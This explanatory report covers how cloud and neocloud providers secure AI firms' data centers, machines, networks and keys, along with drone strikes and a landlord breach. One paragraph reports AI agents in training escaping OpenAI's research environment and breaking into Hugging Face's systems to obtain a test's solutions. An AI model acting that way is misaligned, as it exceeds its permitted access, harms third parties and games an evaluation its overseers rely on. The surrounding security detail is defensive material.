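# How large compute providers secure their data centers and networks, and what AI firms gain by sharing them

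## Who runs the computers that AI firms use, and what has to be protected?

Developers train and run large AI models in data centers, buildings that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips and the power, cooling and network links those chips need. Most AI firms rent this equipment from a *compute provider*, a company that owns or runs data centers and makes their computing power available to outside customers or to its own AI teams. An AI firm that rents this way is a *tenant*. Its work runs on equipment that the provider houses and supervises, so the safety of its secrets depends largely on the provider's locks, networks and staff. Rival AI firms are often tenants of the same provider.

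Cost explains most of this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how compute providers could help regulate AI, points to the high upfront cost of the infrastructure and to economies of scale. It adds that training a large model with the methods of the time required chips that were physically close together, which is one reason so much of the infrastructure is in a few very large facilities. Compute is expensive even for firms that rent it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, more than on anything else it needed to operate. The figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, as summarized in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

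### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and landlords

The largest general-purpose compute providers are called *hyperscalers*. The best known are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Heim and colleagues also count Oracle, Apple, Meta and the Chinese firms Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, although Meta uses most of its computing power itself. The big public clouds offer many products besides AI chips, and their customers range from individuals to government agencies.

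A *neocloud* is a newer, smaller provider that mainly rents out AI chips. IDC (2026), a market research firm, gives CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius as examples. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet build data centers out of operating cash, while neoclouds need outside money. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion and an interest bill of $846 million, and it took in more cash from customers paying in advance than from its operations. These figures don't measure security, but neoclouds have to pay their security staff from the same budget.

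Both kinds of provider may rent their buildings from a landlord. In a leased or *colocation* building, one company supplies the site, power and cooling, and another installs its machines. The Cape Fear Advisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a twenty-year lease from the site developer TeraWulf among the deals behind Anthropic's capacity. The lease covers roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus. (The industry measures sites by the electricity they can draw.) The newsletter also describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them back to Anthropic. The building, the chips and the model can therefore have three different owners, and the staff on site may work for a fourth company.

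An AI firm's "own" data centers may still be run by another company. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced sites in Texas and New York, custom built for it with the neocloud Fluidstack. Its prospectus also describes a program named Anthropic Direct, which is meant to reduce its dependence on the big clouds. Forlini reported that under this program, outside partners find the land and power and then manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them for $125.2 billion over five years. This lets Anthropic avoid relying on some of its competitors, but another company's employees still work in the building.

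A tenant can share a server with other customers or rent whole servers, which is known as *bare metal*. Bare-metal tenants usually still share the site, parts of the network, or the *control plane*, the provider's systems for creating, configuring and supervising customers' machines. *Multi-tenant hosting* means serving several customers from any of these shared resources.

### Which AI firms share which providers

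By late 2026 the two best-known independent AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had large contracts with some of the same companies. In April 2026 Anthropic described Amazon as its "primary cloud provider and training partner" and said that it also offered Claude through Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. It also announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of Google's own AI chips. The Next Web (2026) put the new capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, on top of 1 gigawatt in 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, under commitments in Anthropic's amended prospectus, the company must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it never uses the machines.

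OpenAI has published no such filing, so its contracts are harder to determine. The fullest list is in the investor newsletter AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which counts contracts at face value and includes upper limits that the buyers may never reach. It shows about $300 billion going from OpenAI to Oracle, $250 billion from OpenAI to Microsoft, and $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together to Amazon. The exact sums are somewhat doubtful, but Amazon and Microsoft clearly each supply both firms.

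Google supplies Anthropic with computing power while developing competing models. In October 2026, OpenAI's models also became available on Google Cloud, after Microsoft's exclusive license ended earlier that year. They are now on all three major US clouds (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026). A model sold through a cloud may have been trained elsewhere, but a model in a provider's own catalogue normally runs on that provider's machines, so these sales arrangements matter for security too.

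Both firms also buy computing capacity from companies other than the hyperscalers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, reported that Anthropic would rent capacity at Nscale's West Virginia campus for six years. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had agreed to pay the newly launched company Volta $10 billion over six years, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found a further Anthropic commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus. The small provider TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts over six years, as Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. The hyperscalers Microsoft, Amazon and Google also rent chips from neoclouds, according to Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026),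 in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, an article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

SpaceX develops its own AI models and also rents computing power to a competitor, Anthropic, so it fits none of the usual categories. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

### What is at stake

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards. Weights are hard to guard because every group of machines that serves the model needs access to them. Anthropic has built software that moves its work among four families of chips at several cloud providers, which lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. But each additional provider that runs the model is another place from which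 someone could steal the weights.

Heim and colleagues argue that a model's architecture, the algorithms behind it and its training data need protection as well as its weights. A stolen training method can improve every model a rival builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights give the rival only one model, which will become outdated. A method may also fit in a short document, so limits on how much data can leave a building do little to protect it.

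Customers' data is at risk too. People and companies put contracts, source code and medical questions into AI systems, and that material passes through the provider's machines, which also hold the model.

AI firms also need uninterrupted service. Heim and colleagues raise the possibility that an attack on a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services across a country. Service can also fail without an attack. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", and its $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX for two data-center clusters allows either side to cancel on ninety days' notice. Protecting service can conflict with protecting secrets, because running a model at five providers keeps it available when one fails but also gives a thief five places to try. Unlike an outage, which a provider can fix, theft causes a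 lasting loss because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

### Who might attack

Outside criminals mostly want money. They can sell what they steal, demand a ransom for it, or use hijacked chips for their own purposes. They start with no legitimate access and tend to look for the easiest target.

Insiders already have access, and they may work for the AI firm, the provider, the landlord or a contractor that services the cooling. Renting adds to their number, because the provider's staff may be able to reach a tenant's data or machines, which is known as *operator access*. The provider as a company raises a similar but milder worry. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are at once its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute. The statement concerns commercial risk and does not allege that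 any of them has looked at Anthropic's weights.

Only multi-tenant hosting exposes a firm to attacks from fellow tenants. A hostile tenant can rent an account like any other customer, then look for a weakness in whatever separates it from the others. While testing neoclouds in 2026, Nanos and colleagues rented two accounts at one provider and ran their own commands in one from the other. They reported the weaknesses, and the provider fixed them.

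States have more money and patience than other attackers, and they can use all the same methods. An intelligence service can recruit an employee, rent servers under a false name, or buy a stolen password from criminals. For this reason RAND, a US research institute, grades the protection of AI models by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs at security level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5.

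One episode from July 2026 doesn't fit well into any of these four kinds. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got out of its research environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI said the models were trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. According to a timeline by Nanos and colleagues, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on July 13, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21. The agents were outside intruders to Hugging Face but closer to insiders for OpenAI, which had put them on its own machines. An AI firm that rents computers may now have to consider what its own models could do to the provider and the other tenants, as well as what they could do to it.

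### Who has to do what

Cloud contracts divide security duties between the provider and the tenant, which is called *shared responsibility*. For example, the provider must repair flaws in the hypervisor, the program that lets several customers' simulated computers share one physical server, because the tenant cannot reach that layer. Nanos and colleagues urge neoclouds to join a program in which the chip maker Nvidia tells members about flaws before it publishes them, so that repairs are ready before attackers learn of the flaws. The tenant must decide which employees may read the model weights and withdraw that permission when someone leaves. The provider does not know who should have access, and its systems cannot distinguish a former employee with a working login from any other user.

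How responsibilities divide between provider and tenant depends on the product. A tenant on bare metal normally installs and maintains its own operating system, so it has to make repairs that the provider would make in a ready-made service. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI developers rent bare metal from neoclouds, apply "zero-trust" rules, under which a machine gets no privileges merely for being inside the network, and generally allow the operator only read access to its own systems. They apparently do not consider the provider's protection sufficient.

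### The claim to be tested

The case for sharing a provider rests on a short passage in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Heim and colleagues write that AI firms using the same provider "inherently benefit from the provider's comprehensive physical and cybersecurity measures", which in turn benefit from economies of scale and heavy investment. This passage makes two claims. The first is that a large provider can spread the cost of good security over many customers, and the second is that customers get the benefit of that security by using the provider. The first could be true and the second false if the provider mostly protects its own layer well and the thefts happen in the customer's layer.

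Heim and colleagues support the claim mainly by pointing to incentives. Large providers already spend heavily on security because their clients demand it, and some of those clients hold classified government data. These incentives are a good reason to expect competent protection, but they do not show how good the protection actually is. Heim and colleagues also do not compare a shared provider with what an AI firm could build alone, or a large provider with a small one.

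Heim and colleagues add two qualifications. First, providers "remain vulnerable to malicious cyber actors", and the paper cites successful attacks. It concludes that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, may warrant stronger security requirements for the companies that host it, and points to the precautions US rules already require of data centers that handle health and defense data. Second, the provider's measures "could prove ineffective" if AI firms neglect their own security, so each side's efforts complement the other's but cannot replace them.

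The market has also changed since 2024. The paper's examples then were OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, all hyperscalers with long-established security departments. Both AI firms now buy compute from many more providers, including, in Anthropic's case, a startup that was a week old when the deal became public. A firm with many providers gets a different standard of security from each, and if it stores its model weights with all of them, a thief only has to get past the provider with the weakest security.

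## How are the buildings protected, and against what?

Someone who wants to steal a disk of model weights from a data center first has to get into the building. Google's sites have six layers of physical security, according to its public page *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security*. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) describes a walk through them. Wong worked for Google's cloud business, so both accounts come from the company, and neither gives figures on how often an intruder or a test team has got through.

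### From the fence to the server floor

Signs and a fence mark the edge of the property. They keep out the curious, and anyone found inside can't claim to have entered by mistake, but they wouldn't hold up a determined intruder for long. Behind them is the main perimeter, which has a second fence that is hard to climb, a crash barrier, thermal cameras with overlapping views, and guards who patrol at all hours. The barrier stops a truck from ramming its way to the building, and the cameras let guards see as well at night as in daylight.

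The third layer is the entrance. Everyone passes several checkpoints with a badge and an iris scan, so a stolen badge alone isn't enough to get in. Wong describes one of these checkpoints, a tubular doorway called a "circle lock" that has room for one person. It checks the visitor's badge and eyes before letting them through to the next layer. It is meant to prevent tailgating, where an intruder slips in behind an employee. Vehicle gates guard against tailgating too, since each gate must close before the next driver can badge in. A door that stays open too long sets off an alert.

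Deliveries arrive at a loading dock walled off from the rest of the data center. A truck needs approval to reach it, and a guard must be present whenever a shipment arrives or leaves. These measures keep drivers off the server floor, but they don't protect against a server that somebody altered before it was shipped. Chips that check a machine's software are meant to detect that.

Google's fourth layer is a control room, where security staff watch the site around the clock. The fifth is the server floor, where entry requires several proofs of identity, and the sixth is a locked room for destroying disks. Badge readers at every access point enforce "least privilege", the rule that people get only the access their job requires. An employee cleared only for the second layer cannot open a door to the third.

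Many of these protections are standard in the industry. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists barbed-wire fences, controlled entry and cameras as the usual measures at data centers, and notes that they are meant to stop a spy or saboteur on the ground. An AI firm could buy most of them for its own building. Fences and badge readers also offer little protection against a technician who has a legitimate reason to be on the data center floor.

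### What a person on the floor can touch

Data centers need many kinds of workers, some of whom have to open machines to repair them, so Google also plans for an attacker who already has legitimate access to the server floor. In a technical document from May 2024, it describes how it protects the space between a person at arm's length from a machine and the software running on it.

The simplest measure is to limit the ports that someone could plug a device into. Google removes or disables exposed ports on its machines and locks the remaining ones through firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. In a conventional company data center, according to Google, the racks stand open and anyone walking past can push an infected USB stick into a front panel. Google also encrypts stored data and, in some cases, puts the whole rack in a locked enclosure with an alarm.

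Machines also report login attempts, newly inserted devices and signals from tamper sensors. Google's systems combine these reports, because one odd event among millions of machines usually means nothing. A rack door alarm followed by a signal that someone has opened a machine's case may trigger an automatic response. The software on the affected machines can then shut down sensitive services and wipe their data, while the network cuts off the rack. The work moves to other machines, or to another data center.

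The automatic response matters because encrypting disks does not protect a machine in use. A server running a model normally holds the weights in memory in readable form, so a thief with access to the live machine may not need the disk. Google concludes that even an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data", but this holds only if the sensors notice the intrusion and the wipe finishes before the attacker can copy the data. The document describes the design but reports no tests of it. Still, these controls address insiders who are allowed past the fence and the iris scanner, and they would be expensive for a single AI firm to develop.

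Disks get separate treatment because they are small, portable and still hold data when the power is off. According to Wong, Google puts a barcode and an asset tag on every hard drive and scans them from the drive's acquisition to its destruction, so a missing drive should show up quickly. Drives that fail a performance test leave service and go to the sixth layer, where a program overwrites every bit with a zero. If the erasure fails, staff lock the drive away until they can destroy it.

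A thief who got hold of a drive anyway would probably get only an unreadable fragment of a model, because the contents are encrypted and Google splits data into randomly named chunks spread over many machines. Copying the weights over the network, with a login that is allowed to read them, looks much easier.

### When the provider rents the building

All of this assumes that the provider controls access to the building that houses its machines. In a leased building, the landlord runs the power and cooling, so its staff or contractors must be able to reach that equipment. The landlord may also run the gate, the guards and the badge system. The provider still controls its servers, its encryption and any locked racks it brought. The exact division depends on the lease. A tenant with a whole building to itself can presumably set more of the rules than one that rents a hall next to other companies.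 Sealed ports and automatic wiping matter more in leased buildings because they work the same way whoever employs the guards.

The landlord also holds information about the building, which thieves can steal remotely. CyrusOne is a data center landlord with more than 55 sites in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its customers include Microsoft and Meta, according to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider*. In August 2026 ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private, named CyrusOne as a victim and asked for $13 million.

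The group claimed to have floor plans, electrical diagrams, badge-entry records and inventories of physical keys. It also claimed to have customer contracts, passwords and 12.9 million records from the customer-management service Salesforce. Researchers quoted by TechRadar said "you can't patch a building". A company can change a password in minutes, but changing locks and access zones takes months, and the building's layout stays the same. The contracts would add to the danger by showing which customer is in which building.

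CyrusOne had not confirmed any of this when TechRadar's article appeared on August 26, and the hackers had not posted any samples. They later published a set of data, described in *CyrusOne Data Breach* by Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their details appear in a leak. The service found 373,000 email addresses, mostly with business contact details, plus support tickets and other information about the company's operations. It still says only that the data "allegedly" came from CyrusOne, and its entry doesn't mention floor plans, badge records or keys.

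There is decent evidence that thieves took contact details and support tickets, but only their word that they took building plans. The entry doesn't list any plans, but that is weak evidence that none were taken, because the service mainly catalogues personal data and would have little reason to list a wiring diagram. If the thieves did take the plans, they got the layout of Microsoft's and Meta's halls from a landlord's office software, and even perfect security for the two companies' own files would not have prevented it.

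### Attacks from the air

On March 1, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones began hitting AWS data centers in the Gulf. AWS initially described the problem as a "localized power outage", according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a public log kept by Alkira, a networking firm and AWS tenant. AWS later said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

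Besides the damage from explosions, the strikes cut off power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water damaged more equipment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A data center can also fail even if its server halls aren't hit. Kahn notes that cooling units and generators usually stand in the open, and that losing some of the cooling can take a whole site offline.

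Kahn also reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war. An Iranian news agency said that Iran attacked the Bahrain site because it supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian statement, and nobody has shown that the strikes affected military computing. They did affect banks, payment firms and delivery apps, so a tenant can apparently become a target because of who else uses the provider.

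Seven months later the same thing happened on a larger scale in Russia. On October 8 a Ukrainian drone attack set fire to a data center in Sasovo owned by Yandex, the country's largest technology company. The building stood on the grounds of a machine-tool plant with defense industry links, so at first it was unclear which of the two Ukraine had meant to hit, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Drones damaged another Yandex site, in Kaluga, the next day and knocked out a third, near Vladimir, on October 11. Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026) reports that Kyiv called the attacks retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets. By then Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight companies in Ukraine, according to Meduza.

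The reported harm in both cases was lost service and destroyed data, not stolen secrets. The six layers exist mainly to keep people away from data, but a drone operator can do damage without getting near it. A provider could therefore protect a model very well from thieves and still be unable to keep it running in a war. Heavy damage could also put secrets at some risk, because rescue and salvage workers would get close to disks that nobody is scanning any more. Secrecy would then depend mostly on encryption.

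### Why the spare zones did not suffice

Cloud providers prepare for the loss of a building by dividing each geographic *region* into *availability zones*. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and networking, and the zones in a region are meant to fail independently. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should survive a fire or a power cut in either. Suppose each zone has a 1 percent chance of being down on a given day. If the failures are independent, two particular zones will be down together on about one day in 10,000. This calculation doesn't hold against an enemy who picks the targets, because drones that can reach one zone can usually reach its neighbor.

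AWS lost two of its three zones in the UAE almost simultaneously. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this broke the standard recovery plans, which relied on the zones in a region to back one another up. TahawulTech reported on March 2 that the third zone was still running, but customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, and storage and database services were returning many errors. Firms that had planned to restart their work in the surviving zone therefore could not do so.

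Spare capacity is also expensive. A region with three equal zones needs 1.5 times as many machines as its work requires to survive the loss of one zone, and three times as many to survive the loss of two. Yandex regularly practiced shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the load to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. If the six sites are equal, surviving the loss of one takes about 20 percent extra capacity, and surviving the loss of three takes 100 percent.

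The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026) reported that after the first strike, Yandex advised customers to move out of the Sasovo zone but also had to limit the creation of new machines and databases. After the third strike, its cloud went into emergency mode, and the company told customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors. On the day of the Vladimir strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks, and Meduza infers from this that Yandex had not designed for drones. The drills are better evidence, since a company may disclaim liability for something it has prepared for.

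Stored data fared better than running services, though not for every customer. In September AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one particular UAE zone. The damage in Bahrain had reached several zones, which was more than services spread across zones could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Meduza reports that AWS had not finished recovering data in the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in March.

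Customers with copies outside the region did much better. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that, according to AWS, most of them had been able to resume operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. But customers could not always make such copies afterward. MongoDB, a database company whose customers had systems in both regions, wrote in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that systems in Bahrain could neither move to another region nor use backup and restore.

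Yandex said it had restored 97.16 percent of data and could not recover 2.84 percent, but reports differ on what these are percentages of. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) takes them as shares of all customer data in Yandex's cloud and estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) applies them only to data that the strikes affected, which would make the loss smaller. Yandex also said that customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. That claim blames the customers who lost data for not having backups, but it is consistent with what happened at AWS.

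### What could be done about it

The most direct proposal is to shoot the drones down. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom Kahn quotes, suggested that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defense. Data centers are hard to defend because they are huge and cannot move. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles, which Iran has threatened. Governments normally run air defense systems, so a provider would depend on its host country for this protection, however much it spent on security.

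Hiding the buildings is cheaper but may not work for long. Yandex had blurred its cloud data centers on its own online maps, though it isn't known when or why. The Insider still found the Kaluga site's opening date in city documents and its maximum power draw, 49 megawatts, in a notice from the grid operator. After the strikes, Yandex opened new zones without disclosing where they are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. A large AI site needs so much electricity that hiding it from a state seems implausible.

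Copying data to distant places has the best record so far. On March 2 the software company Red Hat was already telling its customers in the UAE to recover from remote backups into other AWS regions, ideally in Europe (Red Hat, *AWS Outage*, 2026). Christian suggests also keeping an emergency system with a second provider on another continent. Both options cost more, and laws often forbid banks, hospitals and government agencies to store data abroad. During the AWS outage, customers bound by such laws had to wait for the local sites to recover. Christian expects that governments may have to change those laws.

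Providers can also protect data by default instead of leaving the decision to customers. Yandex has turned backups on by default and is spreading its cloud over new, separate sites in several Russian regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

Backups let an AI firm recover its models but not its chips. The weights of a finished model take up little space compared with what Yandex lost, so a firm can easily keep a copy on another continent, although it has to guard each copy. Sasovo held two of the three supercomputers that Yandex used to train its models, and the third was in Vladimir. Experts estimated that replacing the damaged equipment at Yandex's sites would take about six months, Meduza reports, and the company moved all three supercomputers to a new location. They run on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily buy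 again. A firm outside Russia that lost a large site could order new chips, but it would probably have to wait for them or rent computing capacity from another company.

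## How do providers secure machines, networks and staff access?

Providers check each machine when it starts, because guards and iris scanners can't detect a server that someone altered before delivery. They then keep checking the software it runs, the machines it connects to and the employees who maintain it. Most public information about these checks comes from the providers' own technical documents, which describe designs and rarely give test results.

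### From power-on to the first job

Firmware is the first software a server runs. Malicious firmware is hard to remove because it starts before the operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation of the software that runs on top of it. A *root of trust* is a chip or piece of firmware that checks a machine's software before letting the machine run.

AWS builds its root of trust into a platform called Nitro. According to AWS (2024), all the rented servers it has launched since the start of 2018 use Nitro. In these servers, the customer's work runs on the main board, while Nitro cards, which are separate small computers that AWS designs, handle storage, networking and commands from the control plane.

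AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how a server checks its firmware when it powers on. One card, the Nitro Controller, starts first, using code permanently fixed in its chip at the factory. That code checks the next piece of firmware, which checks the next. If any piece has changed, the controller cannot decrypt the data it needs to continue, and the server goes out of service. Meanwhile, a security chip on the main board holds the main processors in reset, so they can't execute anything until the controller has checked the main board's firmware too.

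The security chip also protects bare-metal servers. On a shared server, the hypervisor can stop a customer from rewriting the firmware. A bare-metal server has no provider hypervisor, so a malicious customer could leave altered firmware behind for the next customer. On Nitro servers, the chip prevents the main processors from updating firmware. AI developers that rent bare metal from other providers have good reason to ask how those providers protect firmware.

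Google uses its own chip, Titan, to check the software on its machines. As a machine starts, each program takes a fingerprint of the next one, a short number that changes if any part of the program changes. Each machine also has a credential, a secret key with a certificate, which it needs to communicate with other machines. Titan unlocks the credential only if the fingerprints match the versions Google has approved. A machine with the wrong software may start, but it can't join the others or receive customers' data until Google's systems repair it.

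Microsoft uses a similar method, and its *Measured boot and host attestation* explains how the fingerprints resist forgery. A security chip updates a running value at each step: new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program), where a *hash* is a calculation that is easy to do and infeasible to reverse. Software can read the value or add to it, but cannot set it. If a malicious program runs third, the third value and all later ones will be wrong, and the program can't find an addition to correct them. A separate service compares the result with a list of approved configurations. If a machine fails, the service bars it from the fleet, and staff investigate before it can try again. The service also confirms that debugging tools, which could read a customer's memory, are switched off. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* describes another chip, which extends the firmware check to network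 cards and other attached parts.

A root of trust can show that a machine runs approved software, but approved software may still have flaws. When Google fixes a flaw in an operating system, it gives every machine a new credential that only the repaired version can unlock, and revokes the old one. It can do the same for Titan's own firmware. For example, version 5 can derive the keys for versions 1 to 5 but not for version 6, so once Google locks the credentials to version 6, an attacker who reinstalls version 5 can't unlock them. Google acknowledges that an attacker with physical access could still tap the connection between Titan and the main processor to get the decrypted credential. It is working on a standard to prevent this. Until then, protection against such an attacker depends partly on the tamper sensors and locked racks.

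### Which software may run

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company controls which programs run on Borg, the system that assigns work to its machines. An engineer other than the author must approve each code change. An isolated build system then turns the code into a runnable program and attaches a signed certificate identifying its source code. When someone tries to start the program, Borg checks it against the rules for that service before giving it an identity. Even employees with permission to start programs can't start an unreviewed one. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), who work for Google's cloud business, described this as current practice in November 2025.

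The rule has exceptions. In an emergency, an engineer can override the check by giving a reason, and the system then saves a copy of the code and alerts a central security team. A few services have approved exemptions. Google also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, so it uses "alternative controls", which it doesn't describe. This last exception matters more than the others for AI because researchers' experimental code often needs access to model weights, and a dishonest researcher would presumably try to use that code to copy them.

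AWS requires changes to Nitro's firmware and software to be approved by at least one other team member and by a senior engineer in a special review program. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, only the automated release system can use the key that signs the finished code, and it logs every use. AWS releases new versions in waves across zones and regions so that it can detect a bad one before it reaches every server.

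Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had blocked 83 percent of its *pipelines*, the automated systems that build and release software, from fetching components from unapproved sources. A tampered component could still enter through the other 17 percent. AWS and Google may have similar gaps, but their documents don't give comparable numbers.

### How services recognize one another

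Google applies zero-trust rules inside its own network too, so that an intruder who takes over one machine can't freely reach the others. Every service has a cryptographic identity, and its owner lists which other services may call it (Google, 2024). Google still uses firewalls and separate network segments, but not as its main protection.

A list of permitted callers doesn't, on its own, restrict whose data those callers can request. Gmail needs to look up its users' contacts, so the contacts service must accept its requests, and a hijacked Gmail server could request everyone's address book. To prevent this, a central service issues a short-lived ticket after verifying a user's login. Gmail passes the ticket along, and the contacts service returns only that user's data. This mostly limits the damage from a hijacked service to the users whose requests it is handling at the time.

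Microsoft is also putting more barriers into its network. In November 2025, it counted about 500,000 resources behind an enforced network perimeter and another 1.1 million in "learning mode". By July 2026, it had withdrawn public access from more than 732,000 resources and removed 1.4 million unused applications, each of which might have held a forgotten password or permission.

### Encryption on disk and in transit

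Google encrypts stored data, which protects it from malicious disk firmware as well as from thieves. On AWS's Nitro servers, the cards encrypt the data. The keys exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, where neither the customer's programs nor AWS staff can reach them.

Encryption between machines has more gaps. Google encrypts all traffic on its customers' virtual networks and between its data centers. For communication between its cloud workloads, it grants exemptions to high-performance work whose traffic stays within one physically secured site. Google doesn't say which work is exempt, but large AI training runs seem an obvious candidate because their chips exchange data constantly. AWS encrypts traffic between two servers if both have suitable Nitro cards. Microsoft encrypts network traffic "with some exceptions", which it doesn't list in its account of operator access.

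By default the provider holds the encryption keys. Providers commonly use *envelope encryption*, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first. The second key never leaves a protected vault, so the provider can control access to a large amount of data by guarding a small key. At AWS the vault consists of *hardware security modules*, tamper-resistant devices that store and use keys. AWS says in its design goals that keys are readable only inside the modules and only while in use, and that several employees must act together to administer the modules.

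Tenants can also manage their own encryption keys. Google lets them keep the keys outside its infrastructure and see a reason each time its systems request to use one. An AI firm could refuse such a request and make its stored weights unreadable to Google. But this doesn't protect the readable copy in a running server's memory. *Confidential computing* is meant to protect that copy too, using hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory.

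Someone who records encrypted traffic today may be able to read it later with a quantum computer. Microsoft aims to move its critical products to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029. Until then, the risk is probably more serious for customers' medical or legal documents than for model weights, which lose most of their value within a few years.

### Keys that issue logins

A *signing key* is a secret number that a provider uses to issue login tokens, the digital passes that users present after signing in. Someone who steals a signing key can pose as any user whose tokens the key can sign, without needing that user's password. This can be worse than the theft of an encryption key, which exposes the data it encrypts.

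The key should therefore stay inside a hardware security module, which signs tokens on request and never releases the key. An intruder who takes over a machine that is allowed to request tokens can still obtain them, but only until the provider blocks that machine. Automatic replacement limits the damage if a key does get out, provided that services also stop accepting the old one. Staff are tempted to postpone replacing keys by hand because a mistake can lock out legitimate users. Using a different key for each group of customers would keep one theft from exposing them all.

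Microsoft strengthened its handling of signing keys after hackers used a stolen one to read customers' email. A US government review board was concerned that the company had not automated key replacement in its consumer login system, TechTarget reported. In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved its token-signing keys into hardware modules with automatic replacement, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). By November 2025 about 95 percent of the virtual machines that sign tokens for Entra ID, its login service for organizations, ran on confidential-computing hardware. Microsoft had also divided many types of keys into narrower ones, but reported only limited scope for dividing the sensitive keys, where this would help most.

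Services that accept tokens must check that the right key signed each token and that it hasn't expired. If every team writes its own code for this, one team's mistake can let in a forged token. In November 2025, a standard code library checked more than 94 percent of the Entra tokens used within Microsoft. The company was also introducing "stateful" checks, which compare a token with stored records in addition to checking its signature. These records can expose misuse of a key, because a forged token may have a valid signature but won't match any token the provider issued.

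### What the provider's staff can reach

On an ordinary server, an administrator can log in, read the memory and copy files. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's machine or read its encrypted storage. Staff who maintain a server can send only a fixed set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. The system checks who sent each command and whether they are allowed to use it, then logs it.

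The hypervisor has no command line, no general-purpose file system and no networking software. An intruder who broke into it would have few tools and could not reach the network directly, because the Nitro cards control all outside traffic. The cards reject any connection the hypervisor tries to open to them and raise an alarm.

Because of this restriction, AWS engineers can't examine a rare fault on the server where it occurs, so they have to reproduce it with the customer's help on special test hardware. Wilson (2026) adds in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that AWS has written the restriction into its service terms and applies it to servers with AI chips. Wilson is an AWS engineer, but an outside firm has also reviewed the company's claims.

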